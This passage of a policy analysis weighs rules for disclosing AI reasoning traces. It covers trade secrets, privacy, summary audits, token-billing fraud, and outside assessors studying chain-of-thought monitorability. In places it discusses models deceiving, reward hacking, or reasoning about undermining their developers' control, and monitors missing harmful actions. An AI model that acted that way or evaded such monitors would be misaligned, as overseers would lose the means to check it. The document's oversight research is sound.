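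On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He found that xAI was not likely to succeed on any of the three claims at that stage. The takings claim was too abstract, since xAI had to show that the particular information it would publish was a trade secret. It probably did not help that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. xAI appealed to the federal appeals court for the western states and asked it on 18 November to reverse the decision. The court had not published a ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

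The March ruling helps supporters of display less than it may seem to. AB 2013 requires only a high-level description of training data, which a company can write without revealing much. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, stresses that developers don't have to publish their models' parameters or source code. A raw-trace rule wouldn't let companies limit what they reveal in this way, and OpenAI could cite its student experiment as concrete evidence of what competitors would gain. A requirement to publish summaries would be much closer to AB 2013. AB 2013 also covers systems released before the law existed, and the legal commentary on Mondaq describes that retroactive reach as worth watching. A new display law could be safer on this point if it covered only later systems.

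In the European Union, a regulator or court decides disputes over trade secrets under the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling. This would be harder to arrange for millions of traces a day than for one credit score.

### Whether text written for a customer can be a trade secret

Courts have not decided whether a reasoning trace can be a trade secret when the model wrote it to answer a paying customer's question. The company can argue that it sold only the answer. OpenAI encrypts its traces, tests its defences and, since 20 November, has expressly banned attempts to extract protected reasoning. These look like reasonable steps to keep the traces secret, and the higher scores of the student model trained on full traces suggest that the secrecy has value.

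The customer can reply that the text is largely their own facts and ordinary arithmetic. A rival learns nothing valuable from one trace about €8 day passes. The customer also paid for the tokens, directly through a developer interface or indirectly through a subscription. Anthropic and Google once displayed such text to anyone who asked a question, which makes it harder to argue that traces are inherently secret. Later models' traces could still be secret, though, because disclosing an old trade secret doesn't prevent a company from keeping a new one.

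Paying for an AI product probably doesn't by itself entitle users to its traces. Many American states let accountants keep the working papers behind a client's accounts, but many require lawyers to hand over most of a client's file, sometimes including their notes. A legislature could treat traces like the working papers or like the client's file. Either way, owning a copy of a trace would be different from having the right to publish it or train a model on it.

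The company's best argument is that its traces are a trade secret as a collection. American law can protect a combination of facts even when each fact is public, and a million traces together may reveal how a model plans, checks and corrects its work. A court could find no secret in the traveller's trace and still accept that requiring the company to show traces to every user would reveal one. The company might try to preserve secrecy by making users agree not to train models on the traces, but a court would probably hesitate to call them secret if millions of people could read them.

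This makes the argument strongest against showing traces to everyone by default, and weakest against letting a person see one trace about their own case. It also has much less force against audit access, because the examiner owes a duty of confidence and the trade secret stays protected.

### Personal data, dangerous detail and confidential instructions

Some content in a raw trace would be a problem even if no rival saw it. A company can deal with it by showing a summary instead, or by running a filter that scans the trace and removes certain passages. The table sets out what each method is likely to achieve. Its entries are mostly inferred from how the methods work, since there is little public evidence on how often they fail.

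| Content of the trace | Summary | Filtered raw trace |
|---|---|---|
| Steps a rival could train on | Removes much, but a student can still learn from it | Leaves nearly all |
| Passwords and card numbers | Usually omits them | Removes those in a recognisable format |
| Private facts in ordinary words | May repeat them if they affected the answer | Often misses them |
| Dangerous technical detail | Usually replaces it with a general description | Removes most, with some misses |
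| A business's instructions | Can omit them, including any that customers need to know | Removes quotations but may miss paraphrases |

Traces can contain personal data that the answer omits. Green and colleagues reported in 2025 that models acting as personal assistants often put sensitive user data in their traces. When the researchers let the models reason for longer, the answers became more cautious but the traces disclosed more. For example, an assistant filling in a gym membership form might write in its trace, "she takes lithium, the form doesn't ask, leave it out". If the gym could see the trace, it would learn about the lithium even though the form didn't mention it.

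Panfilov and colleagues recovered 315,320 hidden blocks of reasoning from session records that software developers had posted publicly. They found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*). That is about one sensitive item for every 574 blocks. The records came from developers at work, so the rate among ordinary chatbot users could be quite different.

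The developers had posted these records without knowing what the encrypted blocks contained. If they could have read them, some would have noticed the passwords and removed them, so hiding the reasoning probably increased the risk in this case. Showing users their own data does little harm. The risk is greater when someone else sees it, for instance when a shop's AI assistant consults another customer's file, or when a user posts a 15,000-token trace online after checking only the first page.

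Showing dangerous details to anyone is harder to justify. Panfilov and colleagues also found hazardous information in the reasoning behind safe refusals, where the model had worked through a harmful request before declining it. Their finding shows that this can happen, but not how often. When Anthropic displayed raw traces in 2025, it cut dangerous ones short.

A filter that catches 95% of such passages may be enough to prevent accidental exposure, but not to stop somebody who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or over 99%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and the company could close the account. Still, a developer might prefer to withhold the whole trace after a refusal because repeated attempts make a leak more likely. Consumers would lose little,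 since a short reason for the refusal would usually tell them what they need to know.

A business's instructions are the hardest case because the same filter can protect a legitimate secret and conceal something the customer ought to know. The electronics shop may tell its assistant to offer unhappy customers up to €40 before involving a manager, or to refuse refund requests that match a known fraud pattern. If customers could read these rules in a trace, many would ask for €40, and fraudsters would change their methods. The shop can reasonably keep both rules private.

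The line "Shop wants own brand first" comes from the same system prompt. A filter that removes everything resembling the prompt would remove this line too, even though revealing such instructions is one of the main reasons to show a trace. Telling the summarizing model to leave out confidential instructions would have the same effect if the shop could decide what counted as confidential. Lawmakers would have to define that instead, for example by protecting fraud checks and negotiating limits but not instructions about which products to recommend.

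## Writing a requirement and checking compliance

Lawmakers who want companies to disclose more about a model's reasoning still have to decide what companies must disclose, to whom and when. They could make companies show the raw trace with every answer or when a user asks for it. They could instead require a summary that meets accuracy standards, an explanation with arguments for and against the answer, or a list of sources with a log of what the product did. A token receipt would state how much hidden reasoning the customer paid for. Under audit access, only examiners would see the raw traces. Lawmakers could also impose no duty.

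### Eight designs compared

The ratings in the table are judgments of how well each design would serve the five purposes of a display if the company complied.

| Design | Judging an answer | Spotting hidden influences | Contesting a decision | Checking a bill | Public accountability | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace by default | Fair if short, poor if long | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good | Copying, leaks of private or dangerous text, pressure to clean up traces |
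| Raw trace on request | As above, for the few who ask | Fair, for the few who ask | Poor | Fair | Fair | As above, though a limit on requests slows copying |
| Summary with accuracy standards | Fair | Good if it must include sellers' instructions | Fair | None | Poor without an examiner | Examiners; some help to copiers |
| Two-sided explanation | Promising but little tested | Poor | Poor | None | None | Extra computing; objections with no basis |
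| Sources and action log | Good for facts | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair | Records that may contain private data |
| Token receipt | None | None | None | Good if somebody can verify it | Poor | Verification |
| Audit access to raw traces | None directly | Good for recurring patterns | Fair if examiners take complaints | Good | Good if examiners can publish | Staff, security, delay |
| No duty | Up to the company | Up to the company | Up to the company | Up to the company | Up to the company | Companies can withdraw displays at any time |

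If a product shows the raw trace only on request, someone trying to copy the model can request it as easily as a customer can. Limiting the number of requests would protect the model better. A limit of ten traces a month per account would be enough for nearly all honest customers, and it would hold a ring of 4,000 accounts to 40,000 traces a month. Without a limit, the same accounts could collect 400,000 a day by asking 100 questions each.

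The action log depends least on what the model writes. When a chatbot searches the web or opens a page, ordinary software carries out the step and can record it. A log would therefore show that the model checked one pharmacy even if its trace mentioned three, but it would not show how the model weighed what it found.

None of the eight designs would explain a loan rejection very well, because applicants need to know what would have changed the result. Requiring the lender to test that and report it would serve them better. Lawmakers can combine designs for the other purposes. For example, users might get a short list of assumptions and a log, while examiners get the raw traces.

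### One purchase under each design

Suppose a customer asks the electronics shop's assistant for the best headphones under €100. The assistant follows its instruction to favour the shop's own brand and suggests an own-brand pair for €89. Without the instruction, it would have suggested a rival pair that costs €79 and has better reviews.

| Design | What the customer could see | What the customer learns |
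|---|---|---|
| Raw trace by default | "Shop wants own brand first, lead with those" | The real reason, if the model wrote it down and the customer reads that far |
| Raw trace on request | The same line | The same, but only if the customer thinks of asking |
| Summary that must match the trace | "Followed the shop's preference for its own brand", or nothing about it | The reason, if the trace mentions it |
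| Summary that must also report sellers' instructions | "The shop told this assistant to recommend its own brand first" | The instruction, whatever the trace contains |
| Two-sided explanation | "Against: a rival pair costs €10 less and has better reviews" | A good reason to look elsewhere, but not why the assistant preferred the own-brand pair |
| Sources and action log | Three product pages, all for own-brand headphones | Grounds for suspicion |
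| Token receipt | "412 reasoning tokens" | Nothing useful |
| Audit access | Nothing at the time of purchase | Possibly a warning months later, if an examiner publishes one |
| No duty | The recommendation | Nothing, unless the shop volunteers it |

The two-sided explanation might save the customer €10 without revealing the instruction. That could be enough for someone who only wants good headphones, but it wouldn't help a competitor or a regulator who wants to know whether the shop is steering its customers.

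An examiner could check, without reading any traces, whether an instruction in the system prompt changes an assistant's recommendations. The examiner would ask the assistant 100 questions about headphones, then repeat them with the instruction removed. If the assistant recommended the company's own brand 64 times with the instruction and 44 times without it, the instruction probably changed about 20 recommendations. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. This test requires access to the system prompt and permission to change it, so a law that gave examiners access only to traces would leave out the more useful evidence.

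### Proposals for who should see what

*Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proposes different access for three groups. Academic researchers would get raw traces and additional data, such as how confident the model was. In return, they would remove personal data, go through ethics reviews for sensitive subjects and agree not to redistribute or sell the text.

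Businesses would buy licences whose terms depend on the risk of the use, the number of queries and the size of the company. They would have to accept outside audits, limits on how fast they can send requests, and watermarks that help trace leaks. A business that broke the terms could lose access permanently and pay a fine of up to 200% of its licence fees.

General users would see a short account in numbered steps and could switch to a more detailed one. Developers would remove repetition, put equations and code into plain language, and flag ambiguous or biased logic for revision. Users would see a bold warning at the top that the model may make things up and that they must not rely on its reasoning for medical, financial or legal decisions without checking with an expert. They could report unclear passages with a button, and auditors would regularly check the texts for clarity and safety.

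A summary can meet the proposal's standards of clarity and safety and still be misleading. For example, "I confirmed that the group ticket covers three people" is false if the model only assumed it. Under the proposal, developers would also leave out "speculative detours", which could remove the model's statements of uncertainty along with its false starts. The specified fine is for businesses that misuse traces, so it protects developers more than users, although regulators could also penalise developers for violations.

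*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes graduated access that would give businesses more, since those using AI in critical applications would see full traces. The essay doesn't define a critical application or say whether governments should encourage or force companies to give access. Whoever drafts the requirement would have to decide whether tax software or a school's homework helper is critical. Under either proposal, a hospital might see a trace that its patient could not.

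*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) calls on developers to publish how well outsiders and monitoring systems can read a model's reasoning. The July 2026 version, by Davies and Guest, asked developers to give outsiders access and report four indicators. The November update counts access as a fifth indicator. It also asks for details of the model's design, because a model may still write a trace after it no longer needs one to solve difficult problems.

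| Indicator | What a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Third-party access | Raw traces and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders only |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the traces, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests, before and after the later stages of training |
| Detection | The share of harmful actions in standard scenarios that the monitoring system misses |
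| Uplift | How much better a monitor performs with traces than with the model's actions alone |

Researchers can test faithfulness by planting hints, altering steps in the trace, or rewording the trace without changing its apparent meaning. If the model does worse after the rewording, the exact words were carrying information that a human reader could not see.

Uplift is the increase in the share of harmful actions a monitor catches when it can read the model's traces as well as watch what the model does. If a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful actions without the traces and 85 with them, the uplift is 25 percentage points. If a model's uplift falls towards zero, lawmakers have little reason to protect its traces, even if the traces score well on other measures.

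Davies and Bearman count Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as all fully disclosing uplift and partly disclosing the other four. Each company uses its own tests, which makes the results hard to compare. OpenAI has published data and code from its monitorability tests for other developers to use, but some of the tests rely on private or restricted data. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the Frontier Model Forum also favours publishing scores once standard tests exist.

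Davies and Bearman leave the choice of test to developers, partly because a company can train a model to do well on a fixed test. This makes the tests harder to game, but it also makes results harder to compare. An examiner with a bank of unpublished questions could probably reduce both problems, much as an exam board does. The choice of indicators is also uncertain, because the first version's two authors scored the 21 candidates themselves and then consulted about ten researchers.

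A regulator could use these scores to see when a model's traces have become less informative, but the headphone customer could not use them to learn anything about a single recommendation. A company might also publish the scores without acting on them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models and released it anyway.

### What outside assessors can already read

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models. The access included raw traces, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies can therefore show traces to outside evaluators without showing them to the public.

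In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let assessors work inside their companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the clearest right to read traces. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can review the raw traces of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.

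METR can probably read reasoning traces at OpenAI as well. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which METR will study records of the model's attempts in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and such records normally contain the traces. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project that will examine, among other things, whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its developers' control. Apollo would almost certainly need to read traces to do that.

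METR has "employee-like access" at Anthropic, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR had already read raw traces there in early 2026, so the new arrangement probably includes access to them.

| Assessor and company | Can it read raw traces? | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes, for a handful of models | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
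| METR at OpenAI | Very probably | Misbehaviour during a large training run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Very probably | Attempts to escape control |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | The model's internal calculations |
| METR at Anthropic | Probably | Risks from Anthropic's models |

The right to read a trace is separate from the right to publish what it reveals. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI had been speeding up research at the company. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the cuts had affected the evidence, but readers had to take more of the assessment on trust.

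Transluce has similar protection. It controls its report, can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, and will list the access it asked for and did not get. But it can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI approves the staff who take part. The full findings go to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A statute could require that they go to a regulator instead.

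The voluntary arrangements also restrict conversations with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who criticised the assessors' narrow scope and lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. For a consumer rule, the most useful people to interview would include the engineers who wrote the summarizing model's instructions.

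These assessors mostly study whether models might deceive or escape their developers. Their published plans don't include checking whether the summaries in a chat app match the traces. Transluce will read transcripts from training and tests, while a consumer examiner would have to read real customers' conversations about their health, money and relationships. The law would need to let examiners read these conversations and require them to remove names and other identifying details first.

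### Receipts for hidden reasoning

A token receipt would list the number of hidden reasoning tokens behind an answer and their price. OpenAI's developer interface already returns a count, so the hard part is checking that the count is accurate. *CoIn* (2025) points out that a company could report more tokens than the model wrote, or pad the trace with filler. Padding would work even if customers could read the trace, according to *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025).

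CoIn is designed to verify the token count while keeping the trace secret. The company divides the trace into blocks and gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the blocks. The auditor then samples some blocks and checks how well the tokens in each one match the whole block, and how well the block matches the answer. PALACE, the method in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), estimates the count from the question and answer, without the trace.

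Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, defeated both methods. A company could repeat genuine blocks to inflate the count by an average of 1,469% without CoIn detecting it, which would raise a correct $100 charge to about $1,569. It could also raise PALACE's estimate by rewriting its answer in a wordier style.

Showing the customer the full trace reduced the overcharging but did not prevent it. The same text can be split into tokens in different ways. "Tickets" might be one token or two, for example, and the customer can't tell which the model produced. Hoque and colleagues could use this ambiguity to overstate the count by 50.85% without a statistical auditor detecting it. The business that spends $2,500 a day on hidden tokens would then pay about $3,771.

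All these checks rely on evidence from the company that sends the bill. Hoque and colleagues recommend evidence the company doesn't control, such as certification by secure hardware, cryptographic proof of the computation, or a third party that runs the request again. The third party would need the same model and settings and a record of the random choices behind the original trace. Otherwise, its trace might be longer or shorter than the original even if the company was honest.

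These results show what a dishonest company could do, but not how often companies do it. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested 15 real services and found behaviour consistent with inflation in seven. Its method adds an instruction that should lengthen the response. If the company has secretly made a similar change already, the added instruction should have less effect. A weak effect is a reason to investigate, but a service might also write at length for innocent reasons.

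A legislature that wants receipts for developer interfaces should require a count that an examiner can reproduce, rather than a number displayed on a screen.

### Drafting choices from scope to penalty

The first step is to decide which products the rule covers. A rule for "reasoning models" might miss text that a model writes between tool uses or after it has begun to answer. A safer rule would cover all intermediate text that a model generates while handling a request, including text from other models working on parts of the task. The rule must also bind the model's developer, since a company that builds a homework helper on someone else's model can't show reasoning traces that the developer doesn't give it. Otherwise, small companies will tell the regulator that their suppliers provide only summaries.

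A threshold based on the number of users fits a consumer rule better than an existing threshold for large models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that such thresholds ignore computing done after training. They would miss a small model that reasons for a long time on each question. The regulator could test a user threshold by checking how many of the most popular assistants fall outside it.

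The trigger determines when the company must display a reasoning panel. If every question opens one, even a question about train tickets, users will probably learn to ignore it. If the rule applies only to serious subjects such as health, money and purchases, a classifier has to recognise them and will sometimes miss one. An examiner can find these misses by sampling answers that came without a panel and counting how many concerned a serious subject. A button that opens the panel needs no classifier, but only curious users will click it. If very few do, the requirement will have little practical effect.

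Requiring a summary with fixed headings leaves less room for evasion than a general duty to "explain the reasoning". The headings might cover the main assumptions, the sources opened, and any seller's instruction about what to recommend. Companies could still fill them with empty text such as "Assumed the user's information was correct", but the same sentence would appear under thousands of unrelated answers, and a regulator could find it with a simple text search. Companies should also test whether users who read the summary can name the assumption that matters.

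A warning label has to tell users that a trace can be correct and still omit what determined the answer. The label that Chen and colleagues propose as part of tiered access warns only that the model may be wrong. Even a well-written label may have little effect. A company could test this by showing users the labelled panel and asking whether it tells them why the model chose its answer. If most say yes, the label has failed, and the company should not be able to use it as a defence against a complaint about a misleading summary.

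Keeping reasoning traces takes little storage but puts users' privacy at risk. Suppose a chatbot gives ten million answers a day and the average trace takes up 20 kilobytes. Ninety days of traces would then fill 18 terabytes, which fits on one or two large hard drives but would be a vast collection of private conversations. If companies delete too much, however, examiners will receive complaints for which no record survives. One compromise would be to keep everything for 30 days, so that users can complain, and a random one in 1,000 for a year. That sample would still contain 10,000 conversations a day.

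A rule on training should forbid only training that makes traces more acceptable to readers. Developers would probably break it by penalizing awkward text, either accidentally or in a disguised way. Examiners can inspect what the scoring system rewarded and count shortcuts independently. They can also compare the traces' faithfulness before and after the later stages of training, as Davies and Bearman suggest.

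The examiner must be secure, technically skilled and independent of the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disputes. If the company can choose the examiner, define the questions and remove evidence, the reports may be accurate but uninformative. The examiner should therefore have the right to publish a list of refused requests and heavy redactions, which would reveal this problem. The law could let a company object to an examiner over security or a conflict of interest, but not over the examiner's past criticism of the company.

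Penalties should apply to inaccurate summaries, missing records and refused access, but not to embarrassing sentences in a trace, because fining those would encourage developers to clean them up. The amount should depend on how many users the breach affected. If the fine is small and flat, a large company may find it cheaper to pay after each audit than to reduce its error rate.

### Auditing the accuracy of summaries

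An audit can start with a fairly small sample. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's summaries omit a fact that decided the answer. If an examiner draws n summaries at random, the chance of finding at least one of these is:

1 − 0.95^n

If an error affects 5% of summaries, an examiner who checks 59 at random has just over a 95% chance of finding it. Finding no errors in those 59 is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 5%, but it does not show that the rate is zero. The examiner would need to check 299 summaries to have the same chance of finding an error that affects 1% of them.

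Measuring the rate takes more work than detecting a problem. To estimate a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, the examiner needs:

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 456 summaries

If 23 of the 456 summaries omit a decisive fact, the true omission rate is probably between 3% and 7%, using the standard multiplier of 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the legal limit were 5%, a company whose true rate was exactly 5% would exceed the limit in about half of all samples. A fairer rule would impose a fine only when the whole range lies above the limit, which at this sample size takes at least 34 faulty summaries.

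These sample sizes are large enough only if the examiner recognises every omission. If reviewers notice only four in five, the first sample has to grow from 59 to 74. The sample sizes also apply to the product as a whole. If one conversation in 200 is about headphones, a random sample of 456 will contain only two or three of them, and the examiner could easily miss the shop's instruction. An examiner who suspects a particular seller or subject should draw a separate sample from those conversations.

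Checking a summary also requires a test for which facts were decisive. The examiner can compare the summary with the trace, the instructions and the search results, list the facts it omits, and rerun the question several times with each of those facts changed in turn. In the ticket example, shortening the trip from four days to three lowers the price of day passes from €96 to €72, which should change the recommendation. If the recommendation usually changes, the number of days was decisive and belonged in the summary.

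The computing would be affordable, at about $3,400 for 13,680 runs at 25 cents each. That covers testing three omitted facts in each of 456 conversations, ten times per fact. Paying people to read the traces would cost more. If every trace took 47 minutes, one person would need 357 hours, or about nine working weeks. An AI model could read the traces first, and people could then check a random sample of its work and every omission it reports.

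For the audit to work, the examiner must be able to see the following:

| Material | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A complete list of answers from which the examiner draws the sample | The company could choose its best summaries |
| The summary exactly as the user saw it | The company could correct it afterwards |
| The raw trace as the model wrote it | Nobody could tell "assumed" from "confirmed" |
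| The user's messages, the system prompt and the tool results | An influence missing from the trace would stay hidden |
| The same version of the model, with permission to change its inputs | The examiner could find omissions but not establish which ones were decisive |

All of this material comes from the company, as token receipts do, and that creates the same difficulty. Ansari found that 15 of 20 tools for governing models in use already have a commercial technical basis, but that their readiness depends on the company's cooperation. If the company had to file a cryptographic fingerprint of each trace with an outside body when it gave the answer, it couldn't change the trace later without detection. But the fingerprint would not prove that the model wrote the trace.

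Examiners could also question the chatbot from ordinary accounts and save what appears on the screen. A month later, they would request the company's records of those conversations. If a record was missing, or its summary differed from the one they had saved, they would know the company's files were unreliable before relying on them for the rest of the audit.
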